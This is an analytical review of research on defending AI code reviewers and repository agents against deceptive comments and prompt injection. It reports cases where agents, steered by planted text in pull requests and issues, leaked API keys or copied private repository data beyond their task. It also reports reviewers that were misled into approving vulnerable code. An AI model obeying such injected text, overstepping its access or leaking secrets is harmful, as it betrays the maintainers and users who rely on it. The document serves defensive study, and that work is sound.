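Wu and Nita-Rotaru conclude that warnings give limited protection, which is fair for three of the four detectors. On VulnLLM-R, the warning made results slightly worse. Their summary omits the exception, Vul-RAG, where the plain warning cut the final success rate by more than half and did at least as well as the more elaborate separate analysis.

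The detectors' written reasoning helps explain the failures. It often acknowledged that the comment was untrusted and cited the policy, but the comment remained in the input as the analysis continued. OpenVul and VulTrial later restated its claim as an established fact. VulnLLM-R debated at length whether the comment was justified and concluded that it was. Vul-RAG searched the visible code for evidence supporting the comment, which is a reasonable way to check an unproven claim but works poorly when the author has chosen one that the code can't refute.

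The stronger version of the warning included an instruction for the detector to reach a verdict from the code alone, then revise it only if it found a genuine mistake. But the same model did both steps in a single response with the comment in view throughout, and nothing outside the model kept the steps separate.

### Stripping comments and reviewing twice

Software can remove comments reliably because programming languages mark them off from executable code. Thornton tested comment removal and three other defences on four of the commercial models. The second defence reviews the code twice, once with comments and once without, and keeps every flaw that either pass finds. The third runs static analysis first and asks the model to verify the findings. The fourth scans the comments for about 30 suspicious patterns and adds a warning to the prompt if it finds any.

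| Defence | Flaws detected | Earlier misses recovered (of 57) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripping comments | 93.2% | 17 |
| Two passes | 96.1% | 20 |
| Static-analysis hints | 96.9% | 27 |
| Anomaly warnings | 95.1% | 0 |

Thornton compares these rates with 92.5% for the undefended models, but the comparison is not like for like. Anomaly warnings recovered none of the earlier misses, so they could not have raised the detection rate on the same set of cases, yet the published rate rose by 2.6 points. This is probably because the defended runs covered more versions of the comments. Each defence had about 290 runs per model, compared with 100 programs in the baseline, and the extra runs probably include the elaborate deceptions attached to the 30 easier programs. A defence that did nothing might therefore also score around 95%. The ranking of the four defences is more reliable than their differences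 from the baseline.

The test also favoured the winner. Thornton confirmed that static-analysis tools could detect all 100 flaws, so the hints could nearly always direct the model to the right place. Real vulnerabilities are often harder for such tools to detect. Wu and Nita-Rotaru ran three static-analysis tools on their 125 bugs, and the tools found 13. On that benchmark, most reviews would have started without a useful hint.

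Thornton advises against stripping comments because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% with the deceptive comments to 89% without them. But 89% is the model's score on bare code. With the comments, it caught five programs it had missed on bare code and missed one it had caught, a difference compatible with chance under Thornton's own test. A better reason for caution is that stripping can at most return a model to its performance on bare code, as the modest 93.2% suggests.

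None of these runs measured false alarms, which matter most for the two-pass method. Because it keeps the findings of both passes, it produces at least as many alerts as a single pass, and some of the extra alerts will be wrong. It also doubles the cost. Static-analysis hints need only one model review, but the tools also flag sound code, and Thornton's test doesn't show how often a model would wrongly confirm such a flag.

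### A separate code-only analysis

Wu and Nita-Rotaru's third defence also uses two readings but combines them differently. A separate call to the detector first analyses the code with its comments stripped. The detector then reviews the commented code, starting from that analysis, and can still reach a different conclusion.

The results depended on what each system did with the code-only result. VulnLLM-R kept it, and the attack never succeeded against that system, even after five rounds of revision. The attack's success rate against OpenVul fell by about half, to 49.6%. Against VulTrial, it fell only to 96.2%, because VulTrial's debate is designed to challenge earlier findings. One of its agents defends the code as its author would, and in runs without the defence, this agent sometimes presented the false comment as a guaranteed feature of the design. The final panel could then dismiss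 the correct finding as speculation.

Vul-RAG had a different problem: after analysing the code alone, it searched its database again with the comment included, and the new results could override its first answer. In the undefended runs, half of the successful comments had worked by pushing out of the search results the past vulnerability that had led Vul-RAG to the right answer.

Some successful attacks on the undefended detectors were probably luck, because an attacker with ten styles of comment and five rounds of revision gets up to 60 attempts at each bug, and detectors are inconsistent. VulTrial, for example, caught 105 of the 125 bugs before one experiment and 98 before another. But VulnLLM-R faced just as many attempts with the code-only analysis in place and none succeeded, so for at least that detector, the comments must account for most of the attack's success when it was undefended.

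A gate can go further and make the code-only finding binding, so that a review that includes the code comments can add alerts but can't cancel any. Thornton's two-pass method combines its results this way. Nobody has tested it against an attacker who revises the comments, but the code-only pass never sees them, so revising them should gain the attacker little beyond the occasional lucky verdict. In the bookshop example, the alert on the unsafe query would stand regardless of the audit comment.

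### Filtering out unverifiable comments

The fourth defence in *ALIBI* uses a separate language model to remove comments that the visible code can't confirm before the review begins. The model would normally keep a comment that describes what a loop does, but it would remove the bookshop's audit claim.

With this filter in place, fewer than 3% of the attacker's comments succeeded against any of the four detectors. The results were so consistent because the filter runs before the detector, so it works the same way whether the detector uses debate, retrieval or voting. The attack also suited the filter unusually well, because the filter was designed to remove claims about code and tools outside the file, and the attacker's comments relied on such claims because the detector couldn't disprove them.

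Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested the filter only on replayed comments, the strongest of each style from the earlier attack, so the attacker could not see the filter's decisions and revise in response. An attacker who could might find claims that look checkable but mislead, or might write text to manipulate the filter, which is itself a language model reading untrusted input. The plain warning held replayed comments to 17.1% on Vul-RAG, but that rate more than doubled once the attacker could adapt.

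The filter's percentages also appear to count comments, whereas the other rows of the table count bugs. Vul-RAG's rate of 0.4% can't be a share of 111 bugs, because one bug would be 0.9%. With ten comments for each bug, a rate of 2.8% could in the worst case mean that at least one comment succeeded on about 28% of the bugs, though the true figure is probably lower because the same bugs are likely to account for several of the successes. Filtering still looks like the strongest of the four defences on three detectors (VulnLLM-R did better with the separate analysis), but its lead is smaller than the table suggests.

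### Redacting descriptions and commit messages

Code comments are only part of what an author writes. Alexopoulos and colleagues removed some of the text from the 32 pull requests that had been approved after revision, then resubmitted them.

Blanking the description stopped 12 of the 17 attacks on Claude Code but only 4 of the 15 on CodeRabbit. Also removing the commit message and code comments from the remaining 16 changes let the reviewers catch 12 more. The other four were still approved, one by Claude Code and three by CodeRabbit.

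Alexopoulos and colleagues nevertheless write that redaction restored detection in "all relevant cases". This is correct on their definition, which leaves out the four survivors because those changes also pass with a plain description that only names the changed files, so persuasive text was not the reason they passed. The Claude Code case affects only a configuration that its project advises against. The three CodeRabbit cases came from a bug in that product's review pipeline, and when the researchers imitated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected all three in each of five repeat reviews. Redaction undid all 28 approvals that depended on the text, but a project relying on it would still have let in 4 of the 33 vulnerabilities.

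The approvals also varied between repeat reviews. When Alexopoulos and colleagues submitted the approved pull requests for five more reviews each, with all the text in place, Claude Code approved them again in 76% of the repeats and CodeRabbit in 66%. This gives a defender little protection, because an attacker needs only one approval. But it affects how to read the redaction results, because a repeat review alone would overturn some approvals. For CodeRabbit, blanking the description stopped 27% of the attacks, while repeat reviews with nothing removed failed to approve 34% of the time. The two figures may count unclear verdicts differently, but they give no sign that removing the description alone helps CodeRabbit. For Claude Code, blanking the description stopped 71% of the attacks, far more than the 24% expected from repetition.

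Full redaction has firmer support, because rejections of plainly described changes were much more stable. In ten repeat reviews of each change, Claude Code gave approval in 7 of 160 reviews (4%) and CodeRabbit in 11 of 130 (8%). A gate that allows unlimited resubmission will therefore still sometimes approve a harmful change without any persuasion.

Once the description was removed, also removing either the commit message or the comments was enough to stop Claude Code from approving extra changes. CodeRabbit still approved one extra change when only the comments remained, and a different one when only the commit message remained. An author can put the same argument in any of these places, so a gate that redacts one should redact all three.

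Redaction also has to cover what the reviewer's tools read. In one case, CodeRabbit searched a file for the function that makes text safe to display and found its name in a comment the attacker had added. It cleared the change, although the code didn't call the function. Redacting the prompt would not have prevented this if the agent could still search the original file.

As with ALIBI's filter, the attacker did not adapt to the defence. Deleting descriptions, commit messages and comments still leaves the names of files, functions and variables, and any text the program displays. The author chooses all of these, and removing them would make many changes unreadable or alter what the program does.

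### What the reviewer loses

Honest comments and descriptions help reviewers, and how much removing them hurts depends on the task. *LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) reports a test on software that moves assets between blockchains. One model gave correct diagnoses in 306 of 400 runs with the original comments, and in 218 without them. Most of the gain across models came in scenarios where the comments gave clues about the planted flaw. A model may have named a missing check because a comment described it, rather than by working out from the code that it was missing. Such a diagnosis is weak evidence of skill, but it is still useful to a gate. If a comment describes a check that the code never makes, the mismatch is a sign of trouble, and removing the comment hides it.

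Repairing code seems to depend on comments even more. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that models trained on commented code did about two to three times better at fixing bugs when the test code had comments too. A repair has to match what the programmer intended, but many vulnerabilities are visible without knowing that. Thornton's accurate comments, which warned of the flaw, raised the commercial models' detection by at most three points, although those models had little room to improve.

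Descriptions and commit messages are harder to do without than comments, because a reviewer also has to judge whether a change serves its purpose. Mitropoulos and colleagues also object that, with Copilot, reviewing without the description conflicts with how projects normally work, and that someone has to suspect an attack before choosing to do it.

Running both kinds of review avoids most of this loss. One reviewer reads everything and judges whether the change does what it should. The other reads only the code, and its security findings stand until something other than the author's text resolves them. The drawback is false alarms on sound changes that look unsafe out of context. Suppose the bookshop's query pasted in one of five fixed sort orders, defined in another file, and an honest comment explained this. The code-only reviewer might still raise an alert, and because the comment couldn't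 clear it, someone would have to open the other file and check.

It is unknown how often a code-only review would raise false alarms, because Thornton tested only programs with flaws, Wu and Nita-Rotaru tried their defences only on vulnerable functions, and Alexopoulos and colleagues redacted only pull requests that carried an attack. A project can estimate its own rate by running the code-only review on a few hundred changes it has already merged and counting the alerts that turn out to be wrong.

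## What limits the damage if a reviewer follows hidden instructions?

Names and displayed text left in the code after redaction could still carry hidden instructions, and no current model resists all of them. A careful project therefore assumes that its AI reviewer will eventually follow one, and limits what the reviewer could then do.

In the bookshop example, the damage depends on the permissions of the job that runs the reviewer. If the job holds the database password, the reviewer could publish it in a comment. If the job can run commands, the reviewer could download and start a program the attacker chose. If it can write to the repository, the reviewer could alter other files, and if it can approve pull requests, the reviewer could approve this one and any others the attacker has open. Several of these actions would do more harm than the unsafe query.

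### What researchers reached through repository agents

In a demonstration called Comment and Control, the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University put an instruction in the title of a pull request. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, an automated reviewer, then posted its own API key (the credential it uses to call its model) as a comment, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. The technique also worked on agents from Google and GitHub. According to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, Google's agent leaked its API key in an issue comment, and GitHub's Copilot agent read an instruction hidden in the body of an issue and wrote several access tokens into a commit. The attacker needed no server because the instructions and the leaked secrets both passed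 through GitHub.

Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a second demonstration, in which the security company Noma attacked GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs AI agents inside repositories. An outsider posted an issue in an organisation's public repository, and the agent that processed it copied data from the organisation's private repositories. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, adds that the agent had read access across the whole organisation and posted the data as public comments. Noma disclosed the flaw in July 2026, and Cross found no confirmed case of anyone exploiting it.

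In both demonstrations, the agent misused access it had been granted. An agent that answers issues in a public repository seldom needs to read private repositories, and a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the GitLost leak. The Azure DevOps case Underhill describes has the same cause, since the agent acts with a developer's permissions.

### Restricting the job that runs the reviewer

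Least privilege is the security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. For an AI reviewer, it leads to a few controls.

| What a hijacked reviewer could do | Control |
| --- | --- |
| Read secrets or private code | No secrets in jobs that outsiders can start; a token limited to the repository under review |
| Run harmful commands | A disposable sandbox, with a list of permitted commands and network addresses |
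| Change files | A read-only token |
| Work from instructions the attacker rewrote | Prompts and settings loaded from the trusted main branch |
| Post approvals or leaked data | A separate program that checks and posts the result |

By default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to jobs started by a pull request from a fork (an outsider's own copy of the project), as OODA Loop notes. But an AI reviewer usually needs at least one secret, the key for its model, so a project that wants to review outsiders' changes has a reason to override the default. It is safer to keep the key in a separate service that forwards the reviewer's requests to the model. A hijacked reviewer could then run up a bill but couldn't read the key.

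The sandbox is necessary even if the model never obeys a hidden instruction. A reviewer that builds the project or runs its tests runs the author's code, which can look for credentials or contact a server without any help from the model. Inside the sandbox, a list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones. According to VPN Central, the Comment and Control disclosure warns that an agent can get around a ban by using a different command with the same effect.

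Network restrictions would not have stopped the leak from Claude Code Security Review, because the key leaked through a GitHub comment and the reviewer needed access to GitHub. That is why a separate program should post the result. The program can also search the text for secrets first. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this kind of filter against an attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect a secret eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary application code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of filter works best on secrets it can recognise, such as a known key. It would have more trouble with GitLost, where the leaked material could be any private file.

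Loading the reviewer's settings from the main branch prevents a simpler attack. If the reviewer reads its instructions from the pull request's copy of the repository, the bookshop's contributor can edit the instruction file in the same change as the unsafe query. The reviewer should load every file that affects its behaviour from the main branch, including those that list permitted tools or define start-up commands. A change to one of these files then takes effect only after it has passed a review under the old settings.

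### Training the model to tell instructions from data

These controls limit the harm from a hijacked reviewer. Model developers also try to prevent the hijack, and the bookshop's query shows why this is difficult. Passing the search term separately fixes the query reliably because SQL has a grammar that separates commands from data, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and a model receives its instructions and the code it is reviewing as one stream of text.

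Developers have tried to create the missing boundary by training. They can train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and both above anything a tool returns. Preference training pairs each input containing an injection with one response that ignores the injection and one that follows it, and rewards the first. Spotlighting needs no training. Like a prompt warning, it shows the model where outside text came from, in this case by marking or encoding the text.

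These methods do well against attacks written in advance but poorly against attackers that adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks in which an agent reads poisoned emails, messages and files. Against spotlighting, prewritten attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of scenarios, but the rate rose above 95% when an automated attacker could revise its text in response to failures. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model with preference training, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences in all, most of them with success rates above 90%.

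Models have improved since then. The most recent adaptive test, reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), used 100 scenarios in which the attacker could add text to one tool result. The attacker tried to make the model call a harmless tool unrelated to its task, for example to log someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Sixteen attacking agents worked in teams, shared notes, and had up to 320 attempts at each scenario. A model counted as resisting a scenario only if every attempt failed.

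Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust target when the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon. It resisted 87 scenarios through the first 150 attempts and 66 through all 320. The smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted ten. Three models with downloadable weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) resisted one each.

Kurakin and colleagues turned off the filters normally used with the Gemini models, so a deployed product might do better. They also chose harmless goals, because a model may refuse to steal a password even if it can't tell who gave the instruction. The results may therefore overstate the risk to an API key. They are more relevant to a false approval, because reviewers approve pull requests every day and the model has no obvious reason to refuse.

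Resistance depended heavily on the attacker's strength. Gemini 4 Argon resisted at least 99% of scenarios through 150 attempts when Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, compared with 87% against the stronger attacker. A reviewer that passes every injection test this year may fail next year, even if it hasn't changed, because attackers will have better models.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

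Another approach is to design the system on the assumption that the model may be fooled. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees. In the simplest, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In another, it commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted.

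CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it divides the work. A privileged model sees the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. When a step involves untrusted text, the program passes the text to a quarantined model with no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call. Untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes, but can't add new ones.

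Tracking values is a form of information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each piece of data carries one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may see it. A value computed from several inputs takes the stricter label of each kind, so anything derived partly from untrusted text is untrusted, and anything derived partly from a secret is secret. Ordinary code then applies rules to the labels. A rule against posting secret data in public would have blocked the comment containing Claude Code Security Review's key, regardless of why the model wrote it.

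Costa and colleagues tested their system, FIDES, on AgentDojo with a fixed set of attacks. They checked the results by hand and counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent and none against FIDES. When they switched the rules off, 21 succeeded against FIDES, so the labels protect an agent only when something enforces them. But applying the rules to the basic agent cut the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%, because the agent was no longer allowed to act once it had read anything untrusted. FIDES recovers some of this loss by storing untrusted data in named variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading.

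### Attacks that use the expected tool

AgentDojo's attacks try to make an agent do something unrelated to its task, such as sending an email to a stranger. An attacker who wants a pull request approved doesn't need that, because giving a verdict is the reviewer's task. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 90 cases for this kind of attack, which they call task tampering. In 31 of the cases, the agent is a maintainer bot that handles text from outside contributors to an open-source repository. The planted text is meant to corrupt a decision the agent already has to make, sometimes with an instruction and sometimes with a false statement about the rules or the facts.

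The table shows averages over five models, each tested in 1,433 attacked runs per defence. The last column comes from separate runs without an attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Removing suspected injections (part of a system called DRIFT) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
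| Rules on tool calls (Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. It blocked few harmful calls here (8 of 116 in the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined in detail) because those calls used tools that the task required. The filter that removes suspected injections did better overall, but it worked much better against instructions to the agent (2.4% of attacks succeeded) than against false statements about the current facts (12.1%). The bookshop's audit comment is a false statement of this kind.

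CaMeL's 1.3% attack success rate on the tampering benchmark is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that completes only 13% of its tasks has few opportunities to do harm. On AgentDojo, it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar pattern on another set of new test cases, where CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. CaMeL probably completed so few tasks on the tampering benchmark because they depend heavily on values the agent must find in retrieved text, which CaMeL's rules often forbid it to use.

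Most of this evidence comes from tests that used attacks fixed in advance, and spotlighting also looked strong in tests of that kind. Narisetty and colleagues ran one of the few adaptive tests of a system-level defence, using Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model. The standard AgentDojo attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack tailored to Progent succeeded in 2.6%. They caution that the tailored wording may have been less persuasive to the agent, so the test is weak evidence of how well Progent would stop a determined attacker.

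CaMeL's central guarantee depends less on such tests, because no wording can influence a model that never reads it. An attacker would instead look for mistakes in the labels or the policy, or for indirect leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one such leak. If a program takes one branch when a secret value is 1 and another when it isn't, anyone who can see which branch it took learns whether the value is 1, even though no secret data was sent.

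### The bookshop's change in a quarantined reviewer

Code review suits these designs better than general office work in one respect. The task is the same every time, so the bookshop's maintainers can write the plan themselves, once, as an ordinary program. They don't need a privileged model to invent one for each pull request, and the program needs only a few steps:

1. It loads its settings from the main branch and fetches the changed files with a read-only token.
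2. It sends each file to a quarantined model, which has no tools or secrets, along with fixed questions. One of them asks whether any database query includes text that a user typed.
3. The model answers in a set form: yes or no, a line number, and a category from a list. The software running the model enforces this form, so the model can't return a sentence.
4. If any answer is yes, the program blocks the change and posts a standard comment giving the line and category. If every answer is no, it records a pass.

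Suppose the contributor replaces the audit comment with an order to approve the change and reveal the job's passwords, and the quarantined model follows it. The model can't reveal the passwords because it doesn't have them, and its output has no field for them. It also can't run a command, edit a file or approve a different pull request. But it can answer "no" to the question about database queries. The program then records a pass, as designed, and the unsafe query goes through. The original audit comment could have the same effect without giving any order.

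An injection can also disrupt a review even if the reviewer doesn't follow it. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections into agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted instructions in only 8.4% of attacked runs, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. The bookshop's program should therefore treat a missing or malformed answer as a reason to block.

Sending each file to the model separately also prevents text in one file from affecting the model's judgement of another, which is why Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this approach for batches of documents. In the bookshop, an instruction hidden in a help page couldn't change the answer about the search code. However, a reviewer can find many flaws only by looking at several files together, and showing the model more files at once gives the attacker more places to put text.

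Developers will also want more explanation than a line number and a category provide. The quarantined model could write a paragraph for people to read, but no other agent should treat that paragraph as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed the risk by connecting three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planting an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent read the database, and the second put a summary of the results into a request to the third. Although every agent kept to its own plan, the third treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

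A review system like Cloudflare's has similar boundaries, because its specialist reviewers send written findings to a coordinator. Any project where a coding agent reads review comments and fixes the code automatically has them too. To protect such boundaries, Peters-Gill and colleagues send trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels.

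### Why the verdict stays exposed

Costa and colleagues rank answers by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice among eight categories carries three, a line number in a 500-line file carries about nine, and free text has no limit. They argue that a system can often let a one-bit answer influence its actions even when the answer comes from untrusted text, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. Their example is an assistant that checks whether an email contains a meeting request before creating a calendar entry. If someone manipulates that bit, the harm is usually small.

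In code review, that one bit may be all the attacker wants to control. A stricter rule, that no untrusted data may influence a consequential action, would protect it but would also make automated review impossible, because a verdict that depends on untrusted code is itself untrusted. Any gate that uses the verdict has to make an exception to the rule for the decision the attacker most wants to influence.

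These designs can therefore stop untrusted text from triggering actions outside the plan, but they can't guarantee that the verdict is right. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL explicitly doesn't try to prevent attacks whose only effect is misleading text, such as a false summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* concludes from a formal analysis that an injection in a two-model agent can't add a tool call, but it can make an answer wrong, and the plan will then use that answer.

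Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a close parallel, an assistant that ranks job applicants. If a separate model scores each résumé, an applicant can't use inserted text to discredit the others but can still inflate their own score. The researchers consider this tolerable because an applicant could achieve the same thing with an especially good-looking résumé. That reasoning doesn't apply to a code gate, whose purpose is to keep out harmful changes that look good. The quarantined design still limits a successful attack to a pass on one pull request, so the remaining question is how much a pass should count for.

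## How does a reviewer's answer become a decision, and where can that go wrong?

Before a change to the bookshop's code can merge, ordinary software has to read the reviewer model's answer, apply the project's rules, record an approval on the hosting platform and allow the merge. A mistake at any of these steps can let the unsafe query through even if the model found it.

| Step | What can go wrong | Safeguard |
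| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the answer | The software mistakes code quoted in the review for the verdict | A fixed format with a separate field for the verdict |
| Handle a missing answer | A crash, timeout or garbled answer counts as a pass | Fail closed |
| Apply the rules | The author edits the rules in the same pull request | Load the rules from the main branch |
| Record the approval | It carries over to a later commit, or the wrong account posts it | Tie it to one commit and one verified reviewer |
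| Merge | The code changes after the last check | Merge only if the commit is still the same |

### Reading the verdict

Many AI reviewers answer in prose, which is hard to turn into a decision, and a gate has to do this in software. In the experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, two people with security experience did it instead. They independently labelled each review as an approval, a rejection or unclear, and the more cautious label was used if they disagreed.

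The crudest method is to search the review for a phrase such as "approved". Suppose the bookshop's contributor adds a code comment that resembles the reviewer's usual closing line. A careful reviewer might quote that comment to criticise it. If the software finds the quotation first, it records an approval even though the reviewer recommended rejecting the change.

A strict output format prevents this. The gate requires a record with named fields: a verdict that can only be "pass" or "block", and a list of findings, each with a file, line and category. The software running the model can enforce the format by excluding, at each step, any text that would break it. Quoted code then stays inside a text field and can't be mistaken for the verdict. The gate should reject a record with extra or repeated fields, because two programs may use different values when a field is repeated. It must also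 handle incomplete records, since a model can reach its length limit before finishing an answer.

The gate should also compare the verdict with the findings. A record that lists an SQL injection and still gives a pass contradicts itself, and the safe response is to block. A rule outside the model can also block every SQL injection, whatever severity the model assigns. At Cloudflare, where a lone warning still leads to approval, such a rule would catch a serious SQL injection that the model had rated too low, but not one that it had put in the wrong category.

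### When no clear answer arrives

A merge gate fails closed if it blocks the change whenever a check crashes, times out or gives an unclear answer. A redaction test gives a rough idea of the benefit. Alexopoulos and colleagues blanked the descriptions of 32 attacks that reviewers had approved. The reviewers then rejected 16, approved 13 and gave unclear answers on three. A gate that blocked only clear rejections would have let in 16 of the vulnerabilities, while one that required a clear approval would have let in 13.

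In normal operation, AI reviewers sometimes return no answer. According to GitHub, Copilot's reviews stop when their budget runs out. In November, GitHub fixed a bug that made some reviews report a false failure just after starting and discard their results. An attacker may also be able to cause a failure, for example with a change so large that the review times out. If the system counts a timeout as a pass, the attacker's change can pass review without fooling the model.

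A partial failure is harder to notice. Copilot uses GitHub Actions, the platform's automation service, to gather context from the whole project. If that service is unavailable or the job fails, GitHub still generates a review, but a more limited one. A gate that receives only the resulting approval can't distinguish a limited review from a full one.

Failing closed stalls changes when a review fails for technical reasons. Cloudflare's system runs about 130,000 reviews a month, so if one in a thousand failed this way, about 130 would stall every month. Retrying helps, and Copilot now retries a failed or timed-out review once, switching to another model if the preferred one is unavailable. But a gate should retry only after a technical failure. Because a reviewer's verdicts vary, rerunning a review after a rejection gives the attacker another chance at approval.

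### Tying the approval to the code

Git, the version-control system behind GitHub and GitLab, identifies each commit by a hash computed from the files, the commit message and the earlier history, so changing a single character produces a different hash. If an approval is tied only to the pull request, the bookshop's contributor can submit a safe version of the search, wait for approval, and then push the unsafe query, but an approval tied to the safe version's hash doesn't cover the second version.

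GitHub dismisses a Copilot approval when new commits arrive, but doesn't start another review unless someone requests one or an administrator has turned on reviews of new pushes. (A separate branch setting controls whether approvals by people are dismissed.) If the contributor pushes the unsafe query while the review is still running, the approval of the old version could arrive after the push that should have cancelled it, and so might not be dismissed. The gate should therefore record the latest commit's hash before the review begins and check at merge time that it hasn't changed. GitHub's merge interface accepts an expected hash and refuses to merge if the latest commit differs.

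The commit hash doesn't cover everything the reviewer relied on. The main branch may have changed since the review, and two changes that are safe separately could be unsafe together, so the approval should also record the version of the main branch that the reviewer saw. The author can also edit the pull request's title and description without changing the commit hash. If they influenced the verdict, the approval needs to include a hash of that text too.

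### Proving who approved what

The approval must also come from the right reviewer. If a gate accepts any comment with the expected heading, or any check with the expected name, another bot or a hijacked coding agent could post one. Since November, GitHub's API has provided explicit attribution fields for Copilot's reviews and comments, so a gate no longer has to rely on a display name or the text itself.

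A signed record gives stronger proof. The reviewer's operator signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. In-toto, an open framework for such records, defines a standard statement that identifies its subject by hash and gives the type and details of the claim. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded security requirements for producing software. Its best-known record, build provenance, links a finished program to the source and the build system that produced it.

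Combining the two would let the bookshop's deployment system trace each release back to a commit and check for a signed review of that commit. The review record would contain the hashes of the commit and the main branch, the versions of the reviewer and the policy, the checks performed and the result. The signing key has to be inaccessible to the model and to any job that runs the author's code, since a hijacked job could use the key to sign its own approval.

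A signature doesn't show whether the verdict is right. If the audit comment misled the reviewer, the bookshop would have a validly signed record of a wrong verdict.

### A decision rule outside the model

The project can put these checks into a short program that treats the model's verdict as one input among several:

```
decide(pull_request):
    head   = latest commit in pull_request
    base   = latest commit on the main branch
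    policy = policy file from base
    record = signed review of head against base

    if record is missing or has the wrong signer:      BLOCK
    if record does not fit the format exactly:         BLOCK
    if record.verdict is not "pass":                   BLOCK
    if any finding is in policy.blocking_categories:   BLOCK
    if any required check on head is not "success":    BLOCK
    if a person must approve head and has not:         WAIT

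    merge only if head and base are still the latest
```

The program can merge only at its last line, so a crash before that line leaves the change unmerged. It also never uses the model to decide whether an exception should apply. A busy project would need a queue for the final step, because otherwise each merge would change the main branch and invalidate the reviews of every other waiting change.

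A commercial product now works similarly. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Ship, a set of agents for GitHub pull requests, in beta in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the part that handles approvals reads a policy file from the default branch, finds the rules that match the changed files, applies the strictest and counts the approvals. A rule can depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a classifier, which is a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is.

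Using a classifier makes the rule depend on the model's judgement again, which brings back the risk of manipulation. Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, argues that classifiers should add reviewers and never remove them. This restriction is sensible because an attacker who convinces such a classifier that the bookshop's change is harmless avoids the extra scrutiny but still faces the normal requirements. Mawer also criticises the product's permissive starter policy for leaving the files that steer coding agents unguarded.

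The product's documentation shows how easily configuration can undo a good rule. The Claude Approvals check blocks a merge only if an administrator makes it a required check in GitHub. A rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a code review by itself, so Anthropic warns that Claude can approve an unreviewed change. Policy conditions also can't depend on test results, so the tests need their own required check.

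Even a trial in observe mode, where the product reports what the policy would decide without enforcing it, can mislead a team. ryanvale (2026), in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, points out that the check then usually ends as "neutral", which GitHub treats as passing. Adding the policy file can also stop automatic code reviews of the files it covers, unless a rule requests them. A team could therefore see a passing check on a change that gets less review than before the trial, so the pseudocode accepts only "success".

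### What a Copilot approval counts for

Before September 2026, Copilot left only "Comment" reviews, which never counted towards a project's required approvals, according to an earlier version of GitHub's documentation. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. The assessment doesn't affect merging by itself. But if administrators enable Copilot approvals, Copilot can submit an approving review that counts like a teammate's, which can be enough in a repository that requires one approval.

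The feature is in public preview and off by default. GitHub explains that an enterprise can keep it off everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations. An organisation can turn it on or off for all its repositories, enable it for selected ones, or let each repository's administrators decide. Repository administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

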